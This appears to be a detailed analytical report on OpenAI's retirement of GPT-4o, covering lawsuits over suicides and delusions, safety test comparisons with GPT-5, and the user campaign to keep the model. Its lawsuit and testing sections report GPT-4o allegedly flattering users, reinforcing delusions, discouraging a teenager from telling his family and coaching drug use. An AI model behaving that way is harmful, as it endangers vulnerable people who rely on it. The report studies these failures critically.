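| Share of cases involving GPT-4o | Its rate of cases compared with other chatbots |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.6 times as high |
| 70% | The same |
| 80% | 1.7 times as high |
| 90% | 3.9 times as high |

The Human Line Project's statement is consistent with every row of this table. The project's cases are also not a random sample, since people who had heard about GPT-4o in the news may have been more likely to contact the group.

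Some ChatGPT users would have become mentally ill whatever the chatbot told them. If one person in 10,000 had a first psychotic episode each year (an invented figure), about 50,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 would have had one within a year. A few hundred reported cases can't establish whether GPT-4o raised that number, because reporters and support groups hear about only a small fraction of cases.

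OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries converted to 560,000 people. According to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025), 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal intent. The two groups may overlap.

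These figures show how many people in distress use ChatGPT, but not how many it harmed. They also can't be used to compare GPT-4o with GPT-5, because OpenAI took its sample after GPT-5 had become the default and gave no matching estimate for the months before. If OpenAI had also sampled conversations from June 2025 in the same way, it could have seen whether signs of psychosis became less common when the model changed.

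The timing of the reports is harder to explain by the number of users. GPT-4o had been the default since May 2024, but OpenAI's leaders didn't start receiving strange emails from enthralled users until March 2025. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about 40% between March and August, which seems too little to explain a new kind of problem. The updates to GPT-4o in early 2025 are a plausible cause. But OpenAI was also improving ChatGPT's memory, and growing press coverage may have led more people to recognise what had happened to them and report it.

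### The lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April. Their *First Amended Complaint* describes how he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and found it "always validating". He later told it about his suicidal thoughts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family.

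Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content. If that count is right, the company's software detected the danger many times, but no effective response followed. In that case, both the model and the service around it failed, and replacing GPT-4o would not necessarily have fixed the service.

OpenAI replied in court in November that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. The company argued that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* adds that OpenAI accused the family of quoting selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. Outsiders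 therefore cannot judge whose account is fairer. Both sides' facts could be correct, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and still do harm in other messages.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Four concern deaths, by suicide or otherwise, that families blame on ChatGPT, and users who survived filed the other three. With the Raine case, the suits cover five deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

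The plaintiffs all say that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to remember intimate details, imitate human empathy, agree with users and keep them talking, and that this made people psychologically dependent on it. They also say OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing or warnings. In one case, described in Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, Karen Enneking alleges that ChatGPT told her 26-year-old son, Joshua, that disclosing an imminent plan would bring human intervention, but that nobody came when he disclosed one. Tech Justice Law represents her, so its account gives only her side.

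Later plaintiffs have blamed GPT-4o for other kinds of harm:

- In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported the claim that ChatGPT had intensified her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself.
- In April 2026, a woman alleged that the model had fed her former boyfriend's delusions and led him to harass her, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026).
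- In May 2026, the parents of a 19-year-old student sued over his accidental overdose. They say GPT-4o had acted as a "drug coach", Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) reports.

On 3 February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court combined 12 of the California cases for joint handling. OpenAI supported the move, and the Raines opposed it. By 1 December, the group had grown to 33 suits, with Judge Ethan Schulman presiding, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

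The parties are still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can owe damages for a defective design even if it was not careless. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", which would put it outside those rules. Courts have disagreed on this question in social media cases, as National Law Review explains. In 2023, a California judge treated Facebook as more like a service, while a federal judge decided to examine each disputed feature separately.

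States have also sued OpenAI, beginning with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They cite sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent, but their suits cover much more than GPT-4o, including children's data and the behaviour of AI agents.

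The number of lawsuits does not show whether GPT-4o was unusually harmful, because a widely used model would have more plaintiffs even if it were no more harmful than others. Families also tend to sue months after a death, so most cases will involve the older model for some time after a company replaces it. The alleged problem was not unique to OpenAI either, since two of the law firms involved had already sued another chatbot company, Character.AI, in October 2024 over a death.

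In one of the newest cases, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March 2026 and died the following month. His father alleges that the chatbot romanticised death and drew his son into dark philosophical conversations. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so a later model almost certainly wrote those messages. If the allegations are true, removing GPT-4o did not end this kind of harm, though it may have made it rarer.

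### What happened when researchers tested the models

Tests avoid the base-rate problem because researchers can give each model the same situations and compare the answers. In the most detailed public comparison, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a small model from the GPT-5 family, on 14 conversations about emotional problems. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of each conversation in advance. The topics included grief, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts, a teenager looking for an AI friend and a user trying to form a romantic relationship with the chatbot.

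Each conversation had ten user messages, and each model went through it five times. This produced 2,100 responses. Another AI model then scored every response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, taking the earlier messages into account.

| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
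| Keeping appropriate boundaries | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 |
| Overall | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

GPT-5-mini was better at recognizing crises, while GPT-4o gave more cautious advice and was more likely to tell people to ask a doctor. The differences in crisis recognition and advice were statistically significant, but those in empathy, boundaries and the overall score were not.

GPT-4o had some serious failures that the averages don't show. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, its average score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns. It missed the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini never averaged below 7.8 in the same conversation. With a lonely retired person who was becoming dependent on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score fell to 4.0 by the eighth turn, while GPT-5-mini's stayed close to 10.

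GPT-5-mini did worse than GPT-4o in other situations. When a user asked for advice about panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for advice safety, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o. It also gave more unsafe medical advice to a user who tried to manipulate it with guilt.

The overall score depends on the weight given to each quality. Keeman and Keeman gave crisis recognition 30% of the total and advice safety 20%. With those two weights swapped, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini would both have scored 9.20. The usual argument for the original weights, that missing a suicidal teenager is worse than giving questionable advice about panic attacks, seems right. But the study is better evidence of a trade-off than of a general improvement in safety.

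The study also has several weaknesses as a test of whether GPT-4o was dangerous. None of the 14 conversations involved a user with delusions, which are central to many of the reported cases. For most users, GPT-5-mini was not the main model that replaced GPT-4o. Keeman and Keeman used the API and list the model only as GPT-4o, so they may have tested a 2024 snapshot that behaved differently from the version people used in ChatGPT in 2025.

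The scoring also needs independent checking, because Michael Keeman founded the company that makes the scoring software and no human experts have yet verified its ratings. Style, especially apologetic wording, can sway AI judges, but it seems unlikely to explain a fall to 3.6 on its own.

Psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's use of technology, compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. It also gave advice suited to conditions such as eating disorders, rather than a generic recommendation to call a crisis line. She called this advice "truly beautifully done".

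This may be the same change that Keeman and Keeman counted against the newer model. Their scoring penalised advice they thought a chatbot should leave to professionals, while Vasan's team valued specific advice. Whether GPT-5 was safer in this respect depends partly on whether a chatbot should give such advice at all, and clinicians may reasonably disagree about that.

The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on emotional use also tested GPT-5 in conversations that imitated mental health crises, and found that it did significantly better than the old model. But GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who said they felt addicted to chatbots, a weakness particularly relevant to users about to lose GPT-4o.

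### OpenAI's own measurements

Soon after launching GPT-5, OpenAI reported in *Helping people when they need it most* that the new model gave at least 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. OpenAI had also measured much less sycophancy in GPT-5.

OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 and had outside mental health experts review more than 1,800 responses. The updated model gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 52% fewer in those about self-harm and suicide, and 42% fewer in those involving emotional reliance, according to Neowin's *OpenAI says GPT-5 can recognize and respond to mental health crises*.

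These are large improvements, but we can't tell from a percentage reduction how often either model failed. If GPT-4o had given a bad response in 40% of the test conversations, a 39% reduction would mean GPT-5 still gave one in about 24%. OpenAI also had an interest in a good result while it was defending itself in court, although the expert review makes the figures more credible than an automated score alone would.

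News reports often put these results next to more dramatic ones from OpenAI's comparison of two versions of GPT-5, from 15 August and 3 October. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of acceptable responses on OpenAI's automated tests rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania, from 77% to 91% for suicide and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. The lower figures are for the August version of GPT-5, not GPT-4o.

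The model that replaced GPT-4o in August gave an acceptable answer in only about a quarter of the psychosis and mania tests. It probably did better in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built these tests around situations its models were handling badly, and that the error rates do not represent normal conversations. GPT-4o might have scored even lower. But the figures show that in August 2025 OpenAI was moving vulnerable users to a model that still had serious problems, and that much of the improvement came two months later.

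### The missing evidence on long conversations

Many of the worst cases involved people who had talked to ChatGPT for hours a day over weeks or months. OpenAI acknowledged after the Raine suit that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A model might respond well when a user first mentions a strange belief, but start to go along with it after 200 messages in which the user treats it as true.

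Keeman and Keeman's ten-turn conversations were long enough to show GPT-4o getting worse as a conversation went on, but not what happens after hundreds of messages. Their scripted user also continued the same way whatever the model said, whereas in a real spiral the person and the chatbot influence each other.

Vasan's team found GPT-5's main weakness in longer conversations, where the chatbot could not pick up harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. OpenAI claims that the October version is more than 95% reliable in longer and more difficult conversations. But if someone had 20 long conversations, each with an independent 5% chance of going wrong, there would be a 64% chance of at least one going wrong. Failures are unlikely to be independent, and most would not cause a crisis, but a low failure rate per conversation is less reassuring for someone who talks to the model every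 day.

The tests therefore support the claim that GPT-5 responded better than GPT-4o to a visible crisis. They provide much less evidence about whether it was better at preventing a delusion or dependency from building up slowly, which is the more distinctive danger in the case reports. GPT-5 was less sycophantic, which is some reason to expect that it was better at this too.

### People who said GPT-4o helped them

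Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. He said it had also helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. "Getting rid of it is evil," he said. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said her AI companion had made her more confident. She said removal could cause many users great distress and might lead to suicides.

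These accounts are the same kind of evidence as the reports of harm, so there is no good reason to dismiss them while accepting those reports. The base-rate problem applies to both. Neither Estrella nor the parents of someone who died can know whether GPT-5 would have done better or worse.

The reports of benefit may also leave out some of the harm. A user can feel understood by a chatbot that is making them more isolated, as Altman worried in August 2025. But heavy users who say they are better off may be right. For example, the users with disabilities who called GPT-4o an important aid in Duchesne and Xu's survey were well placed to judge whether it made their lives easier.

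Research on other chatbots makes it plausible that GPT-4o had some benefit. Keeman and Keeman cite a clinical trial in which Woebot, a chatbot designed for therapy, reduced symptoms of depression in young adults. Woebot is a very different program, so the trial does not show that GPT-4o was good for people. The month-long MIT and OpenAI experiment did use GPT-4o but had no comparison group without the model.

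Researchers would have had to assign people at random to GPT-4o, a newer model or no chatbot, and follow them for months, to learn whether GPT-4o was more harmful. Perhaps GPT-4o helped far more people than it harmed, and GPT-5 would have helped nearly all of them with fewer failures. Some people may also have opened up to GPT-4o because of a manner that GPT-5 lacked.

### Colder, but safer?

Many users complained that the newer models were colder but no safer. OpenAI's management took the complaint about coldness seriously. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, according to four people with access to the company's internal messages.

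Keeman and Keeman's finding on empathy is weaker evidence against users' accounts than it seems. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which left little room for one to score noticeably higher than another. The scale also measured whether a response recognised and validated the user's feelings, which a stiff-sounding response can still do. GPT-5 may therefore have been as empathetic as GPT-4o by a psychologist's definition but colder in tone.

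Keeman and Keeman's data gives little support to their suggestion that GPT-4o was less consistent and that users remembered its occasional moments of unusual insight. GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, and o4-mini's varied the most. A simpler explanation is that users missed GPT-4o's tone, its familiar habits and perhaps its flattery, none of which the study measured directly.

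Independent researchers and OpenAI both found that GPT-5 handled crises better than GPT-4o, so the claim that the newer models were no safer is mostly wrong for GPT-5. The critics do have a fair point about the decline in advice safety and about later releases such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which broke OpenAI's self-harm rules more often than its predecessor in difficult simulations. A newer model is not automatically safer, so each replacement needs to be compared with the model it replaces.

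### How strong was the case for removal?

In August 2025, OpenAI had good safety reasons to stop making GPT-4o the default. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and responded better in emergencies. Most ChatGPT users had never chosen GPT-4o, so they lost little when the default changed.

The case for also taking GPT-4o away from people who wanted to keep it was only moderate. No outside group had yet published a comparison of the two models, and the new one handled psychosis and mania poorly in difficult tests. OpenAI had made no plan for people whom a sudden removal might harm, such as those who relied on the model to cope. Warning users and moving them over gradually would have addressed most of the safety concern with less risk.

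By February 2026 the evidence that GPT-4o was the less safe model was much stronger. The updated GPT-5 had done well in OpenAI's expert review, and the Stanford and MIT teams had both found improvements over GPT-4o. Altman had also said publicly in October that GPT-4o "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", even though he faced lawsuits over the model and had strong reason not to say so.

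But removing GPT-4o could now protect far fewer people, because changing the default in August had already moved most users to another model. If about 800,000 people still chose GPT-4o each day, and they were as likely as other users to show signs of psychosis or mania, about 560 of them would have done so in a given week, compared with 560,000 across ChatGPT. People who chose GPT-4o may well have been more vulnerable than average, but even if they were ten times as likely to show these signs, about 99% of the people showing them were already using another model.

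Since September, OpenAI had also been routing sensitive conversations to models it considered safer. If this worked well, the final removal added little protection. But it may not have worked well for delusions and dependency, which can develop through messages that each look harmless. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, which suggests that routing was not enough.

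The safety case for retiring GPT-4o in February was therefore reasonable and better supported than in August, but not overwhelming. Several hundred or a few thousand vulnerable people might have been safer with a newer model. But an unknown number of them were losing something they said kept them well, and nobody had tested whether losing it would hurt them more than using it did.

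## Why did the retirement of February 2026 hold?

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and did not bring it back, although its supporters protested at least as loudly as in August 2025. The most likely reason is that OpenAI knew much more the second time. It had six months of data on how many subscribers chose the model, and it planned the retirement expecting some of them to be upset. But it had also given some notice, released warmer models and become the target of lawsuits, and one retirement can't show which of these changes mattered most.

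### The months between the removals

When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August 2025, it did so only for paying users, a smaller and more committed group. It soon limited what they could use the model for. On 2 September, as Wu recounts, it announced a router that could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". On 27 September, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 in the middle of a chat about a sensitive or emotional topic.

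A subscriber could therefore select GPT-4o, discuss a novel with it, mention that one scene reminded them of their mother's death, and get the next reply from a different model. This changed almost nothing for people who used GPT-4o to edit marketing copy, but people who thought of it as a companion could no longer have many of the conversations they cared about most with it, even though "GPT-4o" stayed in the menu. Routing was in effect a partial withdrawal of the model, and OpenAI kept it in place despite the complaints.

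Those complaints included a new petition, whose signers wanted OpenAI to stop passing off another model as GPT-4o, according to 量子位. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) claimed that the router reacted to almost any personal or role-play language, not just to signs of distress. In the campaign's own survey, 79% of respondents who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid said that routing made it harder or impossible to use. Most respondents were committed supporters, so the survey can't establish how often the router misjudged a message. The campaign also called the switching silent, overlooking the announcement of 2 September, which would have been easy to miss.

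Meanwhile, OpenAI was worried that its safer default model was not popular enough. In October, Turley told all employees in an urgent alert, called a "Code Orange", that the new version wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he also described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". The goals in a linked memo included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

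Keeping GPT-4o would not have helped OpenAI much in reaching the 5% target, because too few people still used it, though its admirers felt more connected to it than to anything else OpenAI offered. If the 0.1% of users who still chose GPT-4o each day was a share of daily users, the target was fifty times as large. To reach it, OpenAI had to make the default model more likeable.

OpenAI responded to the August feedback partly by offering more choice of tone. By November, users could pick a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It later wrote that the feedback had "directly shaped" both models (OpenAI's announcement of the retirement). These settings can make a model chattier or more affectionate, but they don't turn it into GPT-4o, which had different weights.

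Questions about GPT-4o overwhelmed all others at a livestreamed session in late October, according to the Wall Street Journal article in To Vima. Altman told viewers that the model was harming some users, but promised that paying adults would keep access to it, at least for now. The #keep4o movement also quotes him as saying that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o".

On 18 November, OpenAI told developers that in three months it would shut down "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API version closest to the one in the app. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that a spokesperson had stressed that the schedule applied only to the API. OpenAI had announced no date for ChatGPT, so subscribers had less reason to take the notice as a warning.

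Campaigners later accused OpenAI of having already decided to retire the model and making these statements to keep them subscribed over the holidays. Their evidence is mainly the order of events. "At least for now" and "no plans" are weak commitments that a company can make honestly in October and change its mind about by January. The statements would have been misleading if OpenAI had already decided, but nobody outside the company has established when it did.

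### Fifteen days' notice

OpenAI announced the retirement on 29 January 2026. It said it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini on the same day, along with GPT-5, whose retirement it had announced earlier. It gave what it called "special context" only for GPT-4o, in a few paragraphs explaining why it had brought the model back in August and why it was now retiring it. OpenAI acknowledged that the loss would "feel frustrating for some users".

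OpenAI prepared for users' reactions in ways it had not in August 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that people inside the company had discussed how to break the news respectfully because they expected some users to be upset. OpenAI also published a help document about adjusting to the loss of a familiar experience, and said it had consulted its council of well-being experts on how to support people attached to its models.

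Subscribers had 15 days, half a billing month, between the announcement and the removal. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's promise in August that "we will give plenty of notice" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's deprecation records show that developers got much more time.

| Who lost which version | Date of notice | End of access | Days of notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT users, first removal | None | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
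| ChatGPT subscribers, final removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| Developers, "chatgpt-4o-latest" | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 |
| Developers, May 2024 snapshot | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 |
| Developers, August and November 2024 snapshots | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |

Developers using "chatgpt-4o-latest" got six times as much notice as people using GPT-4o in the app, although the two groups lost access four days apart. Companies usually give developers more time because they have software to rewrite and test. But a subscriber who had spent a year working on a book with GPT-4o, or talking to it every night, might also have needed more than two weeks.

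The notice still gave people time they had lacked in August to save old conversations, ask GPT-4o to describe the character it had been playing, and try other models while GPT-4o was still available for comparison. The notice also gave campaigners two weeks to organise.

The campaign also accused OpenAI of changing GPT-4o's standing instructions during those two weeks so that the model would present the move to a newer one as "positive, safe, and beneficial". This claim rests on the campaign's word, and its press release is not always accurate. It dates the API notice to 28 November, ten days later than OpenAI's records do.

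### The public reason and the internal one

OpenAI publicly attributed the retirement to improvements in its newer models and the small share of users who still chose GPT-4o. It did not say the model was unsafe. According to people briefed on the decision who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping GPT-4o partly because OpenAI had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer alternatives.

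Both reasons could be true, and the question is how much each contributed. Low use meant removing the model would upset relatively few people, and concern about harm gave OpenAI a reason to remove it even though those people would be very upset.

The other retirements suggest that OpenAI would probably have removed GPT-4o before long even if it had been harmless. The company retired GPT-4o's replacement on the same day, and GPT-5.1 on 11 March, four months after releasing it. OpenAI was regularly removing old models from the menu, and GPT-4o had lasted unusually long by comparison.

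OpenAI also didn't treat the model as an urgent danger. It let business, enterprise and education customers use GPT-4o in Custom GPTs for seven more weeks, and left the dated API snapshots running for much longer. Its API policy allows a faster shutdown for safety reasons, but OpenAI did not announce any shutdown of those snapshots in February. It eventually gave three months' notice for the last two, instead of the usual six, and did not explain why. But OpenAI may have been worried mainly about people who talked to GPT-4o as a friend in the consumer app. Using the model to sort a company's customer emails does not pose the same problem, so a real but limited concern about safety would fit what OpenAI did.

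OpenAI had reasons to keep that concern out of its announcement. Families were suing it over GPT-4o, and their lawyers could have quoted any public statement that the model was too hard to make safe. Many of the remaining users also resented being told that their attachment was unhealthy. Both motives are plausible, but nobody has documented that either shaped the wording.

### A protest that was no quieter

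Wu's daily count of #keep4o posts first peaked in August 2025, with several smaller peaks around later changes to the model. It rose quickly after the announcement on 29 January and reached its highest level in the eight months around 13 February, then stayed high for some time before gradually declining.

This rules out the simplest explanation for why the retirement held, that hardly anyone was still protesting. But the post count is only a rough measure of the two protests' size. Each account in Wu's collection posted about ten times on average, and Wu does not report how many different people posted in each month. The count also excludes replies, which made up 40% of the August posts that Lai studied. If people were more likely to plead with Altman directly in August, the count may miss more of the first protest than of the second. The August protest also had less time to grow, because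 OpenAI gave in after about a day, while in February it made no concession to calm people down.

The August protest was probably broader than the one in February. It included people who were angry about the faulty router, the tight usage limits or GPT-5 in general, many of whom never used the hashtag. By February these complaints had mostly gone, and the people still posting cared about GPT-4o in particular.

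Users pressured OpenAI in several ways. A Change.org petition to keep the model in ChatGPT, started in April 2025, passed 20,000 signatures after OpenAI announced the retirement, according to 量子位. Some users posted screenshots of their cancelled subscriptions, and others filled the comments on one of Altman's livestreams. One petition called for "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o".

The #keep4o movement also gave OpenAI until 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on 12 February to restore the model, release its text-only weights and issue a signed apology. Otherwise its members would begin a "Global Cancellation Strike" the next day.

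Nobody has published how many people cancelled their subscriptions over the retirement. A large number could have gone unnoticed in OpenAI's totals, because the company already expected its Plus plan to lose about 36 million subscribers during 2026 as its cheaper plan grew. Even if all of the roughly 800,000 people who may have chosen GPT-4o each day had cancelled, they would have made up about 2% of that loss.

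On 28 February, two weeks after the retirement, thirty-odd people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. 量子位 describes signs, several hundred paper cranes and messages from users about how GPT-4o had helped them in daily life. The crowd was small for a street protest, but the campaign's supporters were scattered across many countries, so attendance in one city is a poor guide to how many people cared.

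### What users could still do

After 13 February, anyone who opened an old GPT-4o conversation in ChatGPT got a newer model. According to OpenAI's help page, updated later, these conversations go to GPT-5.3 Instant or to versions of GPT-5.4. People who had moved to GPT-5.1 because OpenAI recommended its warmer style lost that model too, 26 days after GPT-4o. On 23 July, OpenAI also shut down "gpt-5.1-chat-latest", which it had recommended to developers as the replacement for "chatgpt-4o-latest".

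Some people rebuilt their companions instead. A few days before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that users were building their own versions of GPT-4o. Anyone willing to learn to use the API could do this. A user typically writes a description of the companion's personality and adds a summary of shared memories or extracts from old chats. A small program or third-party app sends all of this to a GPT-4o snapshot with each new message, because the model retains nothing between requests. The user pays by the amount of text rather than a fixed monthly fee.

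The result could only approximate the model that people had talked to in 2025, because the newest version left in the API after 17 February was an older one, the November 2024 snapshot. *Save GPT-4o*, a Change.org petition, asked for an affordable "Legacy Interface" for people who cannot code.

Rebuilding also removed some of ChatGPT's protections. The router that redirected emotional conversations and the reminders to take a break were part of the ChatGPT app, so someone who called a snapshot directly would get GPT-4o's own answers to everything. If OpenAI retired the model partly to protect vulnerable people, it left a way around that protection that would appeal most to the most attached users. The number of people who did this is unknown, but the technical effort probably kept it small.

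This option is now ending too. Under its current schedule, OpenAI will shut down the last two GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027, along with any versions that developers customised through further training. OpenAI says that in some cases developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated computing capacity. A large company might pay for that, but a person who wants to keep one AI companion could hardly afford it.

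The January shutdown will affect people who have never heard of #keep4o. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns website owners that plug-ins they set up in 2024 or 2025 may still be calling GPT-4o or its smaller version. The recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per word but by default reasons before it answers, which can slow down a site or break older code. These users have no emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and some will not learn that they depend on it until something stops working.

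### From "bring it back" to "don't delete it"

As the chances of getting GPT-4o back in ChatGPT faded, campaigners began asking for its weights. The organisers of *Save GPT-4o*, launched on 2 February 2026, wanted OpenAI to release them under a licence for non-commercial research. In July, the opensource4o coalition asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, which permits almost any use, or at least to promise not to delete it.

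量子位 reports another proposal from 7 October, by a long-standing supporter who posts as BlueBeba. He asked only for the finished model, not the training data, methods or internal tools, and compared this to asking for a cooked dish without the recipe. He complained that OpenAI considered GPT-4o outdated enough to retire but too valuable ever to release.

A developer posting on OpenAI's forum, in *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, asked only whether the company keeps the weights of retired models, even in storage that nobody else can reach, or deletes them. The developer did not ask for access.

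The July coalition argued that release would be safe because OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o had rated the model's risks in cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous behaviour as low. This reasonably answers fears that the model could help someone build a weapon, but not the concern that officials reportedly raised in their meetings. The ratings predate the 2025 updates and do not cover sycophancy or emotional dependence. The same report rated the model's ability to persuade people as a borderline medium risk. Anyone with the weights could run GPT-4o without a router or other safeguards, and OpenAI could not take back the copies if this caused harm.

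Organisers of a second petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, pointed out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had released the weights of two older models, and said that nothing technical prevented OpenAI from doing the same. They may be right, but few individuals could run GPT-4o at home. The organisers estimate that the model has 200 billion to 500 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). At the usual two bytes each, the weights would take up 400 to 1,000 gigabytes, while a top consumer graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. Even a heavily compressed copy would need several such cards. Most users would have to rely on another company to run the model, and that company could also withdraw it.

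The organisers of that petition seem to have recognised the problem, because they also promised guides to recreating a GPT-4o companion with models whose weights were already public. No company could retire such a companion, although it would not be GPT-4o. One guide was for a small model that beginners could manage, and the other was for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger Chinese model.

By the same estimate, keeping a promise to preserve the model would cost little, because a thousand gigabytes fits on an ordinary hard drive. OpenAI would not have to run the model, support it or let anyone use it, so the cost of storage can't explain why it has not replied. It may not want to reopen the subject or set a precedent for every later model.

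By 11 October 2026, *Save GPT-4o* had 472 signatures, about 2% of the 23,930 on the petition to keep the model in ChatGPT. The comparison is rough because the ChatGPT petition had been open much longer and had attracted more attention. Still, it suggests that most supporters wanted to keep using GPT-4o in the app and were much less interested in a file they could not use.

### Why August and February turned out differently

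The two removals differed in almost every respect that might have affected the outcome.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who lost access | Free and Plus users | Paying users who still selected GPT-4o |
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| OpenAI's knowledge of demand | Poor, since GPT-4o was the default | Six months of data on who chose it |
| Sensitive conversations | GPT-4o answered them | The router could send them to other models |
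| Replacement | GPT-5, with a router that failed on the first day | GPT-5.2, with controls for tone |
| Lawsuits over deaths | The first came later that month | A dozen or more suits over deaths and other harm |
| What executives expected | Nearly everyone would be pleased | Some users would be upset |
| Outcome | OpenAI promised GPT-4o back within about a day | OpenAI did not restore it |

Advance notice is the easiest of these explanations to doubt. It may have prevented some of the shock of August, when people opened the app and found the model gone. But posting increased during the 15-day notice period, so it did not prevent a protest. OpenAI had also given 30 days' notice before retiring its old voice mode in 2025, twice as long as GPT-4o's subscribers got, and still postponed that retirement when users objected.

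The drop in GPT-4o users is a better explanation, especially because OpenAI could now measure it. In August, OpenAI had no good way to tell how many of its roughly 20 million subscribers cared about the model.

By January OpenAI could estimate the potential loss much more easily. If 800,000 people chose GPT-4o each day, each paid $20 a month and all cancelled, OpenAI would lose $192 million a year, or slightly under 1% of the $20 billion revenue rate it had expected to reach by the end of 2025. If one in ten cancelled, it would lose about $19 million. These losses were smaller than OpenAI might have feared in August. When Altman brought the model back, he had said that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support it, and OpenAI later used that information to justify the retirement.

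OpenAI's own choices affected how many people used the model, so that information was not neutral. It had put GPT-4o behind a paywall and in a submenu, and routing had made it less useful to the people who liked it best. Some of them left before January, so they were not counted and could not threaten to cancel. These steps probably made the final removal easier, but I would not call them a deliberate plan to wear down demand, as the campaign does, because OpenAI had separate reasons for each.

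OpenAI credited its newer models with much of the shift, and they probably did help. A subscriber who mainly wanted a friendlier tone could get one from GPT-5.2 by changing a setting. But GPT-5.2 was the default, so most people would have ended up using it whether or not it was a good substitute. Committed supporters didn't accept it as one, and the #keep4o movement described GPT-5.1 as colder and more "managed" than GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote in its retirement announcement that it was still working on personality and on "overly cautious or preachy responses". The newer models may have reduced the number of people who objected without satisfying those who objected most.

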